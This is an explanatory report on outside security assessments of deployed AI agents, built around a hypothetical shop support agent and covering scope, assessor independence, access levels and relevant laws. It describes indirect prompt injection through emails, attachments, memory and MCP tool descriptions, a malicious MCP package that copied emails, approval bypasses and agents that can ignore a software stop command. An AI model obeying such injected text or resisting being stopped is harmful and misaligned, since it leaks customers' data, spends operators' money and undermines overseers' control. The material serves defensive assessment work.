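# Third-party vulnerability assessment of deployed AI agents: scope, evidence and remediation reporting

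## What an outside assessment of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and credentials so that it can act over several steps. In an outside assessment, the organisation that operates the agent (the client) hires an outside person or firm (the assessor) to find out how someone could make the agent leak data or take harmful actions. The assessor tests the deployed configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and approval steps that real users work with. The assessor then proves as much as the evidence allows and tells the client's engineers what to change.

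Six national cyber agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems in which agents hold privileges (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026), but the practice is young and has no settled method. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the field's most important needs. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a firm that sells such assessments.

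A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, support tickets, shared help articles and results from a shipping partner's tool. It can look up customer records, issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, send email, and save notes to a memory that persists between conversations. An outside provider hosts its model.

### The parts of a deployed agent

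A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop as planning, acting and observing the result, repeated until the task is done. They call the program that runs the loop the harness, and the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use "harness" for both, because the two are hard to tell apart once the system is running. The broader usage is more useful to an assessor.

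Suppose a customer emails the shop about a late parcel. The sequence then goes roughly as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets it out for agents in general:

1. The harness assembles one input from the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory, and the email.
2. The model returns a structured reply that requests a tool call, say a lookup of the order.
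3. The harness parses the request and carries it out, using the shop's credentials.
4. The harness adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

The harness operates the refund system based on text the model writes, and the model never touches the system directly. An assessor therefore wants to know whether each safeguard is in the text the model reads or in the code. Gertler and colleagues point out that standing instructions are only something the model sees and that they enforce nothing, so a $200 limit written in the instructions is only a request unless the refund tool also checks the amount.

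The sandbox and the permission rules are separate safeguards, though they are easily confused. The sandbox limits which files, networks and processes the agent can reach. The permission rules determine which actions within those limits run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Gertler and colleagues stress that either safeguard can fail while the other works. For example, a support agent can refund the wrong person even if its sandbox works perfectly.

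Credentials are the keys and tokens the agent uses to prove its identity to other systems, and they limit how much damage an attacker can do through it. If the agent's key to the customer database opens every record, not just that of the customer who wrote in, anyone who can steer the agent can reach every record. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted component with many privileges to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that such an attack looks legitimate in the logs because the trusted agent did carry out the action.

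### Prompt injection

Steering an agent in this way usually means prompt injection, in which text that an attacker controls gets the model to act on the attacker's instructions. The attacker can address the agent directly (direct injection) or plant the instructions in content that the agent will read later (indirect injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him. The distinction is somewhat unclear for a support agent, because a customer's email is both a message from a user and a document from a stranger. Instructions hidden in the email count as indirect injection, since the harness passes it along as material to work on.

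Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbade. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as someone else's problem. The model provider looks bad if the shop's model writes out a dangerous recipe, but the shop has a data breach if the model sends out the customer list.

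A model can obey instructions in a stranger's document because the harness feeds it everything as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and the same layers of the network handle the shop's instructions and the customer's attachment. Tags in the sequence mark which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these sources different authority. But the tags have only a weak effect on which source the model attributes text to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this with classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect which source the model attributes a passage to. In a conversation that included the model's own reasoning, the attribution of those passages depended on their writing style and hardly at all on the tags. They registered as the model's reasoning with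 an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues also found that the success rate rose from 2% where their measure of this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but the mechanism does not depend on specific wording that a developer could block.

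In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, the attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only ever predict the next token, and he calls them "inherently confusable". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

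It is not yet clear whether this weakness is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for models that lack an enforced separation between control and data. Researchers have started to build such a separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small models trained to take system instructions and user input in separate streams. Attacks on them succeeded less often on nearly every benchmark than attacks on ordinary versions trained on the same data. Some attacks still succeeded, however, and the models had only four and seven billion parameters. An assessor looking at the shop's agent should assume that a determined attacker can sometimes fool the model, and should concentrate on what happens after that.

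What the assessor counts also matters. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A filter that spots suspicious text measures only whether an injection is present, but the client needs to know whether the attack worked, for example whether the agent issued a refund the attacker wanted.

### When injection becomes dangerous

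If an attacker fools an agent that can only summarise emails, the result is a bad summary. An agent can be used to steal data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison called the "lethal trifecta". The support agent has all three because it can read customer records, reads whatever strangers send, and can send email. An attachment could instruct it to look up other people's records and email them to an outside address, with every tool working as its programmers intended.

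The trifecta is a test for data theft, though, and an assessor needs a broader one. A fraudulent refund requires untrusted content and a tool that pays out, but no private data. A note planted in the agent's lasting memory might do nothing today and affect a different customer's conversation next week. The assessor therefore needs to look for attack paths, which are routes from content that an attacker can influence to a consequential action. A consequential action is anything the agent does that changes, discloses or spends something outside its own conversation. David C suggests estimating the harm by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In the shop's case, the attacker could access customer records, send mail under the shop's name, and take $200 at a time.

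Practitioners increasingly see the problem as what the agent is allowed to do. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit security group. Vendors' fixes have also focused on limiting what agents can do. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products that researchers broke with this combination, and says the vendors mostly fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the models as easy to trick as before.

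### How it differs from other checks

Clients often already have another certificate or test result and ask why it isn't enough. Each of these checks is worth having, but serves a different purpose from an outside assessment.

| Check | Question it answers | What it cannot show about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of the agent | Can an attacker make this deployed configuration cause harm, and by what route? | That no other attack exists, or that the result holds after the configuration changes |
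| Conventional penetration test | Can an intruder get in through flaws in software, networks or accounts? | What the agent does with hostile text while all the software works as designed |
| Model benchmark | How does a model fare on a fixed set of attacks, compared with other models? | Behaviour with the client's own tools, credentials and approval steps |
| Controls audit, such as SOC 2 | Does the organisation have the controls it describes, and did they operate? | Whether those controls stop an injected instruction |
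| Bug bounty | What will outsiders find if someone pays them for it? | Anything about the parts that nobody tried |
| Rating made from documents | Does the design, as described, contain known weaknesses? | Whether the running system matches the description, or whether any attack works |

An outside assessment of an AI agent overlaps with a penetration test, the practice most similar to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support-ticket agent whose operator adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, exploits authorisation decisions that the agent stored at start-up, and moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A good conventional tester could find most of that. The same tester could find no flaws in a shop's software and still miss an attachment containing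 text that persuades the agent to issue a refund, because the software works as designed throughout that attack. The assessor therefore needs to know how to test both conventional software and an agent's response to manipulative content.

Benchmarks mislead in a different way. A widely used benchmark, AgentDojo, gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, plants an attack in the data, and records whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that CAISI staff ran AgentDojo in January 2025 against a model that had scored well. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) wrote for that model worked 81% of the time. The model is old now, but the reason for the gap still applies,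 because a fixed test contains past attacks and real attackers adapt.

Public competitions partly address this problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded against every model at least once. These results are good evidence about the models but rather thin evidence about the shop, because participants used a web interface to attack scenarios that the organisers had built, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that most of the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off.

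The harness can change a model's results a lot. Gertler and colleagues note that the same model solved 2% of tasks on a coding benchmark in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary result from OpenAI, in which its models' tendency to attack systems outside their remit fell more than a hundredfold under a production harness and instructions. That figure comes from the developer and rests on a single evaluation, but a model's score could still make the shop's agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

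In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant reports on a service organisation's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Such frameworks leave out checks that matter for an agent. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (March 2026) reports on a briefing from a consortium that promotes its own standard. According to the briefing, two AI governance frameworks, NIST's AI RMF and ISO 42001, require committees and documentation but not checks on the parameters of tool calls or logs of injection attempts. One of the briefing's contributors concedes that nobody has yet compared incident rates under the two approaches. Even allowing for the consortium's conflict of interest, an auditor can confirm that a company reviews access rights every quarter without anyone having sent its agent a hostile email.

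Bug bounties are moving closer to real deployments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty that the AI company Reflection is sponsoring with other labs. It covers indirect prompt injection against production agent harnesses. But bounty hunters look for problems that pay well and are easy to find, so a lack of reports about the shop agent's lasting memory may only mean that nobody tested it.

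Rating an agent from its documents takes little work and is more useful than it sounds. Anyone with the support agent's tool list can spot the lethal trifecta in a few minutes. But a document review can identify only hypothesised risks, argued from the design. A validated finding requires someone to produce the harmful effect, have it independently checked and reproduce it. Documents also become outdated, because engineers change harnesses between releases and some agents now edit their own configuration while they run.

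### Who takes part, and what the client receives

The client controls the instructions, permissions and approval steps, and bears any remaining risk. The assessor tests the agent and signs the report. The model provider hosts the model and may update it, but the client cannot repair it. Tool vendors, such as the shipping partner, supply software whose output goes directly into the model's input. The end users are the shop's customers, whose records are at risk and who usually have no say in the assessment.

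Several parties often share responsibility for a single weakness. For example, an instruction hidden in a shipping result might trigger a refund because the partner's tool passed on free text that a stranger could write, the provider's model followed it, and the shop's harness issued the refund without a further check. All three parties could do something about the weakness, but only the shop can act without asking anyone else. Reid and colleagues similarly observe that when agents interact across company lines, controls move progressively out of the deploying organisation's reach. A useful report therefore names who can make each fix.

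Before testing starts, the client and the assessor should agree on a written scope and written permission to test. The assessor then owes the client:

- a record of the deployed configuration under test;
- a findings report that sets out the evidence for each weakness, how firmly that evidence proves it, and how severe it is;
- a remediation roadmap that engineers can work from;
- the results of a retest after the fixes;
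- a statement of the residual risk, plain enough for a named person at the client to accept or refuse it.

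## Choosing an assessor: independence, competence and access

Almost every outside assessor claims to be independent, but the word covers very different arrangements. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the example of the UK government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI, which calls for tests by people independent of the project team but doesn't specify how independent they must be. Both a colleague on another team and an inspector from a regulator would qualify.

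### What "third party" can mean

The shop should have its own security staff test the support agent, since they know the systems and cost little extra. But they answer to the same management as the people who built the agent, and a manager who wants to launch before Christmas can soften or shelve their report. Nobody outside the shop can therefore tell whether the published result is complete.

A firm that the shop hires has more freedom because its staff don't depend on the shop for their careers, but it still wants to be hired again. How much this matters depends on why the shop wants the report. If the shop wants to find its weaknesses before attackers do, the incentives are roughly right, because an assessor who misses them has wasted the shop's money. If it wants a clean report to show a large customer, it will prefer a lenient assessor and can choose one. Zeltser warns in *What to Make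 of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditors who compete for repeat business by promising "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

A hired firm can also be biased toward exaggerating problems if it sells repair work, because it gains from a long list of alarming findings. The shop can reduce both problems through the contract by setting a fee that doesn't depend on the result, sending the report to someone senior to the agent's product manager, and giving the repairs to a different firm.

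An assessor appointed and paid by a regulator, an insurer or a major customer has no reason to please the shop. But the shop then has a reason to show as little as possible, so this arrangement works only if the assessor has an enforceable right of access. The appointing body also has its own interests. An insurer loses money on faults the assessor misses, but it also earns premiums from agents that pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that assessors of this kind "barely exist" for agents, so for most clients the realistic choice is a firm they pay themselves.

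### Three kinds of independence

An assessor's independence depends on its tools and evidence as well as on who controls and pays it. Suppose the shop hires a firm with no ties to it. The firm uses one AI tool to write attacks and another to judge whether they worked, and both run on the same family of model as the support agent. The judging tool might share the agent's weaknesses and miss successful attacks. The firm also relies on logs that the shop's staff could edit, so the logs might be wrong.

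Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis covers who controls the assessor. The substrate axis covers the technical components that the agent shares with the assessor's AI tools, such as the model, the data used to train it to behave well, the tools and connectors, the filters and the hosting. The evidence axis covers who could have altered the records unnoticed.

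| Axis | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team under the same management | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Substrate | Same model family and version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | No shared learned component, a separate route to the data, and origins that others can verify |
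| Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed | Anyone, including the agent, which wrote the account | The operator or the provider, who control the logs | The provider, by inventing a record before anyone has signed it | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware that produced the record |

The audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. The shop's firm scores 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so the audit gets a 0. If the firm moves its tools to another vendor's model and connectors, its score for shared components rises to 2 and the audit's grade rises to 1. To go higher, the shop would need tamper-resistant logs.

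If a vendor won't disclose what its tool runs on, the substrate grade in the table can't exceed 1, because the unknown components may well be shared with the agent. A check that a person repeats by hand counts as grade 3 on this axis, because the person has no components in common with the agent. The choice of model therefore matters most for firms that rely heavily on automated testing.

One argument for taking the minimum is that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. An assessor controlled by the client can be made to sign anything, one with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent misses, and doctored logs can be made to support any story. A regulator's own auditor who used the agent's model and relied on the agent's account of itself would get a 0 under this rule but a 1 under an average, which is more credit than the audit deserves.

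### The arithmetic of shared failure

The case for the substrate axis rests on some simple probability. Let p_A be the probability that the agent misses a fault, p_B the probability that the assessor misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two misses. Then

Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

Suppose the agent and the assessor each miss a fault with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. This rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% at a correlation of 1. Out of 100 faults, the agent would miss 20. An independent assessor would catch 16 of those, compared with 8 at a correlation of 0.5 and none at a correlation of 1.

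Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If n reviewers have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers. Five AI reviewers with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7. At that correlation even a thousand of them would be worth no more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain the correlation with a model that reliability engineers use for backup systems that fail together. On some share of faults, a common component makes every reviewer miss for the same reason. On the rest, each reviewer misses independently. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a common failure on about 11% of faults and a 10% chance of an independent miss on the others. Adding reviewers with the same weakness reduces the chance that all of them miss independently, but it doesn't reduce the 11% of common failures. A single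 reviewer with no weakness in common would bring the joint misses down to 4%.

That 11% is the highest floor consistent with the correlation, and the true one could be lower. Toeda, who replicated the paper's calculations, pointed out that the same correlation can arise when some faults are harder for every reviewer to find, in which case a larger panel would keep finding more. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to plant the faults themselves and use panels of at least three reviewers.

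The paper's best figure for how strongly real AI reviewers correlate comes from Kohli (2026), who found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, so changing vendors may remove less of the problem than a buyer would expect. However, those judges were rating text, and nobody has shown that the figure applies to security tests. Correlation between models is also why the top substrate grade requires a fixed program instead of another model for the most important checks, such as a script that compares every refund with an order.

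The paper's headline number needs more caution. According to the abstract, an internal audit that uses a second agent of the same model family and the provider's logs surfaces 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this figure from assumed parameters, not measurements. They assumed that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses are shared with the agent, so the reviewer catches 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports what it has found with probability 0.6, and multiplying 9.9% by 0.6 gives 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the calculation leaves out whatever the human auditors would find on their own. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems.

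The same model yields a comparison that a buyer might find more useful, based on whichever of four kinds of fault the audit is worst at finding. An outside firm that runs the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records catches and reports 8.9% of such faults. An in-house team with different technology and stronger records catches and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about its tools. These figures also depend on assumptions, but they show how a client could hire an outside firm and still get very little independence.

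They also show that the minimum grade alone can rank two assessors in the wrong order. The in-house team's lowest grade is 1, yet in the main version of the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three criteria, which scores 45.8%. A client should therefore ask for all three grades.

### Judging competence

An independent assessor can still be bad at the job, and clients have few ready-made ways to tell. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, specifications for top-tier AI red-teaming ranked second among the most cost-effective things the field could develop. Some of the survey's authors have a commercial interest, but the ranking still fits a market in which buyers have no agreed standard.

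The shop should ask who will do the work, by name, and what they have tested before. A firm may be strong in conventional software testing and weak in testing for prompt injection, or the reverse, so the shop should check for experience in both. A sample report, with the earlier client's details removed, is more informative than a list of certificates. Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, which sets out the security firm Hacken's method, treats an automated scanner's findings as unconfirmed until a person has verified that an attacker can reach the weakness, that it causes harm and that the result can be reproduced. If the sample report is mostly raw scanner output, the firm has skipped these checks.

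Error rates would be better still. Ghanem and Al-Bander want assessors to publish both the share of faults they detect and the share of false alarms, because a tool can detect every fault by flagging everything. The firm Certisyn has published similar figures for its record-checking system, with 2,940 evaluations over 60 cases and no false alarms on 60 clean ones. The study included no prompt injection, so it provides little evidence about agents. A client can run a crude version of this test itself. The shop could plant two or three known weaknesses in a test copy of the support agent, such as a refund tool that doesn't check the amount, and see whether a candidate firm finds them. It could also leave one part sound and see whether the firm reports a problem there.

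A client with a capable security team may not need an outsider to do everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which the outsider reviews the method behind internal tests, repeats some of them and checks whether the conclusions follow. The Forum wrote this for developers of the most advanced models, but the idea is easy to apply to deployed agents. This approach saves money where the internal work is good, but it relies on the internal team's judgment of what was worth testing. An assessor who doubts that judgment should run a new set of attacks on the agent.

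### How much to show the assessor

Assessors describe three levels of access. Ajayi defines black-box testing as testing through the interfaces available to users and outside programs, without seeing the design. In gray-box testing the assessor also gets the architecture, test accounts, logs and some of the configuration and source code. White-box testing adds the full source code, the standing instructions, the policies, the tool settings and detailed traces of what the system did.

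| | Black box | Gray box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | That a stranger can cause a harm visible from outside | Which step of an attack worked, and which safeguard stopped the rest | Whether a check covers every route through the code, including routes that nobody attacked |
| What it misses | Why an attack failed, and any harm that stays out of sight | Weaknesses in code or settings that the client held back | How the model will react to hostile text, unless the assessor also runs attacks |
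| What it costs | Little of the client's time, but many paid days of guesswork | Some engineering time to set up accounts and logs | The most engineering time, and exposure of code and secrets |

Black-box tests are most informative when an attack succeeds. If a hostile email produces a refund on a test customer's card, the assessor can show that the shop has a problem without seeing the source code. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the assessor can't tell from outside whether the model ignored the instruction, the refund tool rejected the request, or the agent never opened the attachment. The difference matters because a reworded email might get past the model, whereas a check in the tool's code would probably still hold.

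The usual argument for black-box testing is that it's realistic. Real attackers don't receive architecture diagrams, so an assessor who starts with nothing shows what an ordinary attacker could achieve. The assessor also isn't influenced by the engineers' beliefs about where the weak points are. If the shop's security staff don't know about the test, it also shows whether they notice an attack.

A black-box test doesn't realistically reproduce an attacker's position, because an assessor has perhaps two weeks, while attackers are numerous and have as long as they like. Giving the assessor documents makes up for some of the missing time. Some attackers also know the inside of the system, such as a former employee or someone at the shipping partner. An agent can leak its own instructions as well, so the shop shouldn't count on keeping them secret. CAISI's test showed that attacks tailored to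 a model work far better than stock ones, and it would be rash to assume that only the assessor will write them. Engineers also need to know which part failed before they can repair it, and black-box results often don't show this.

The reply is the stronger argument for most clients, who want to know what could go wrong and not only what a newcomer could manage in two weeks. Gray-box access is a sensible default for an agent like the shop's. The assessor can keep much of the realism by spending the first day or two using the agent as an ordinary customer, before opening any documents. White-box access is worth the extra cost where a single check in the code protects a lot of money or data.

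Even white-box work has two limits. First, the shop can't give the assessor access to the model itself, which its provider hosts, so "white box" here means access to everything around the model. Testing may also require the provider's permission. Second, files can be out of date or wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning. The assessor should therefore ask which settings were in force while the agent was running.

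Most of what a gray-box assessor needs appears in the list that Ajayi asks clients to supply. For the support agent, the request would look something like this:

- diagrams of the architecture and data flows, with every outside provider marked, including the shipping partner;
- the standing instructions, the versions of the model and filters, the sampling settings that control how random the model's replies are, and any features that the shop has switched on for only some users;
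- each tool's description and permissions, the identity it acts under, the approval rules, the limits on memory, and the addresses to which the agent may send data;
- a list of actions that should never happen without a fixed check or a person's approval, such as a refund above $200;
- logs that connect each reply to the material the agent read, the tools it called, the permission decisions and what then changed in the shop's systems;
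- a test copy of the system with invented data, and accounts for at least two customers and one member of staff.

The second customer account is easy to forget, but without it the assessor would have to use a real person's data to check whether one customer can obtain another's records. The list doesn't need to include the model's private reasoning. Ajayi rules out requiring it and bases findings on what others can observe, such as tool calls and their effects.

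### What standards and laws require

As of late 2026, several new standards and laws set rules for assessors of AI. None of the four below requires an ordinary company like the shop to have its agent tested.

AIUC-1 is the closest to the subject because it is specifically for vendors of AI agents. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched this voluntary certification in 2025. AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter, and an accredited auditor examines the rest of the evidence once a year. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. That is deeper access than many certificates involve, but Sensiba has a commercial interest in promoting its service.

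The weak point of AIUC's certification is independence. Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to certify, since the standard doesn't define "agent". He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that they would bear the losses on any agent they certified too generously. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which addresses its own conflicts of interest but not AIUC's. If the shop had bought its agent from a certified vendor, it would need to check that the certificate covers the tools, model version and data flows the shop uses, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

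ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The requirements cover impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' competence (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). The standard is mostly irrelevant to choosing an assessor for deployed agents, because it does not apply to a firm that attacks agents but issues no such certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that it does not cover shared technology or the integrity of evidence.

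Illinois has gone further than other states in requiring audits, but only of a few companies. SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Similar laws in California and New York don't, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The size threshold is $500 million, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The act doesn't cover the shop, though it might cover the company that makes the shop's model.

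California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) limits that term to audits of controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test that the shop commissions for its own information would normally fall outside this definition, but one meant to demonstrate compliance with a Californian statute could fall within it. Registration does not prove quality, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse any registered auditor.

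AB 1405 is a useful source of contract terms even for clients it doesn't bind. Registered auditors may not evaluate work that they materially designed, built or operated. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, and nobody on the audit may seek a job with the client while it is under way. The team as a whole must have the skills that the particular system demands. The report must list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, along with any important gaps in evidence or access. Reasonable payment by the client doesn't count as a conflict of interest. The act has no rule about the model behind the auditor's tools, so a client would have to add that question to the contract.

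## Deciding what the assessor must cover

An assessor with two weeks can't try every attack, so the shop and the assessor need to agree beforehand which ones to try. They inventory the agent's parts, record the deployed configuration, draw the trust boundaries, list the attack paths, rank them, and write down what they have excluded and why. The order matters because an assessor who starts by choosing attacks will test whichever parts came to mind first.

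### From the inventory to the trust boundaries

The assessor starts the inventory from the documents the client provided, but has to compare them with the running system. Ajayi divides the system into eight layers, from the model to the hosting, and warns against assuming that a control in one layer protects another. For every tool, the assessor records the identity it acts under and everything that identity can do, which is often more than the tool needs. The shop's engineers may think of the refund tool as something that pays out up to $200, but if the payment key behind it can refund any amount to any card, the inventory should record that. OWASP's guide to scoring agent risks, AIVSS, treats the lack of a single authoritative list of tools as a risk in its own right, since nobody can restrict a tool they don't know the agent has.

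The record of the deployed configuration needs exact versions and dates, because the model's provider and the shipping partner can both update their software at any time. Agent frameworks also change quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports on an OWASP survey of 53 agent projects, seven of which shipped updates at least daily. The fastest averaged a release every eight hours, which would mean 42 releases during a two-week test. The shop should freeze its own versions during the test. Where it can't, the assessor should log the version with every result.

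A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The shop's agent has trust boundaries between the customers and the harness, between the shipping partner and the harness, and between the model and the tools, where the model's text can trigger a payment. The lasting memory is also a boundary, because it carries text from one customer's conversation into another's, but it is easier to overlook because it is inside the shop's own system. For each boundary, the assessor notes who can write on the less trusted side and what code, if any, checks the material as it crosses. A boundary with many possible writers and no check is a good place to start looking for attacks.

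### What to examine in each part

The assessor reads the agent's standing instructions, marks every rule that no code enforces, and looks for secrets such as passwords and tokens. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* summarises OWASP's advice that developers keep such secrets out of hidden context, because outsiders may discover all of it. Hidden context means the instructions, tool definitions and policies that the model receives but users aren't supposed to see.

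Help articles and memory feed stored text back to the model. The assessor finds out who can write to each, how long the text stays there, and whether the shop could find and delete a bad entry. Many agents search this material through a vector store, an index that finds passages by similarity of meaning. According to SC Media's summary, when several customers share such a store, one of them may be able to infer what another's documents contain even though the login checks work. *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025) describes an attacker who spreads an attempt over several sessions so that the agent's earlier refusals drop out of the text the model can see. The scope should therefore include attacks that span more than one conversation.

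Agents increasingly access tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A tool's owner runs an MCP server that provides access to it, and the agent's harness contains a client that connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, its parameters and a description in ordinary language, which the harness adds to the model's input. When the model requests a tool call, the client forwards the request to the server, and the harness adds the result to the model's input.

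Whoever controls an MCP server can put text in front of the model through a tool's description or its results. AIVSS describes attackers hiding instructions in a description so that the model reads them but users don't see them on screen. A server can also become malicious after the client has approved it. Help Net Security reports that the postmark-mcp package went through fifteen clean versions before a new one added a single line of code to steal data. According to Berenstein, the malicious server secretly copied every email to the attacker.

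If the shipping partner supplies its tool through an MCP server, the assessor should compare the descriptions that the harness loads now with those the shop approved, and find out whether a new version can take effect without the shop's agreement. Under Ajayi's checks, the client should also verify that it has reached the right server, and the server should refuse tokens meant for a different service and check permission for each tool and record. The assessor should also see who can connect to the server, since AIVSS cites research that found many MCP servers open to anyone on the same local network.

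To examine identity and authorisation, the assessor traces each action back to the person who asked for it. An order lookup might carry only the agent's identity, or it might carry the customer's, which would let the database refuse to open anyone else's record. The assessor also checks for access left over from earlier tasks. In one of Berenstein's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials after a maintenance job, and an ordinary user later gets the agent to create an unauthorised account through the session that is still open.

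The shop runs only one agent, but many companies connect several. In another of Berenstein's examples, an agent with few privileges sends a plausible transfer instruction to a finance agent, which carries it out without checking what the original user wanted. The assessor should find out whether the receiving agent verifies the sender and rechecks the user's authority. The shop should also ask the shipping partner whether an agent produces the results its tool returns, because that would add a second agent the shop didn't know about.

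A member of the shop's staff must approve refunds above $200. The assessor checks whether the approval screen shows the amount, card and order directly from the shop's records or only the model's summary of them. Berenstein describes a manager who approves an urgent payment to an attacker because a finance assistant read a doctored invoice and confidently recommended the payment. A manager who sees only the assistant's account of the invoice is unlikely to notice the fraud.

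The rules about what can skip approval need the same attention. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers tamper with the environment in which the agent ran its commands. Pre-approved commands then ran whatever the attackers wanted, without anyone's approval. At the shop, two $150 refunds would pay out $300 without approval unless the code adds them together.

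The assessor should also check that the shop can stop the agent. AIVSS warns that some agents have only a software stop command, which they can ignore. A simple way for the shop to stop the agent from outside is to revoke its keys. The assessor should establish who can do this outside working hours, how long it takes, and whether refunds already in the queue still go out. If the logs don't show which actions the agent took before it stopped, the shop won't know which customers to contact.

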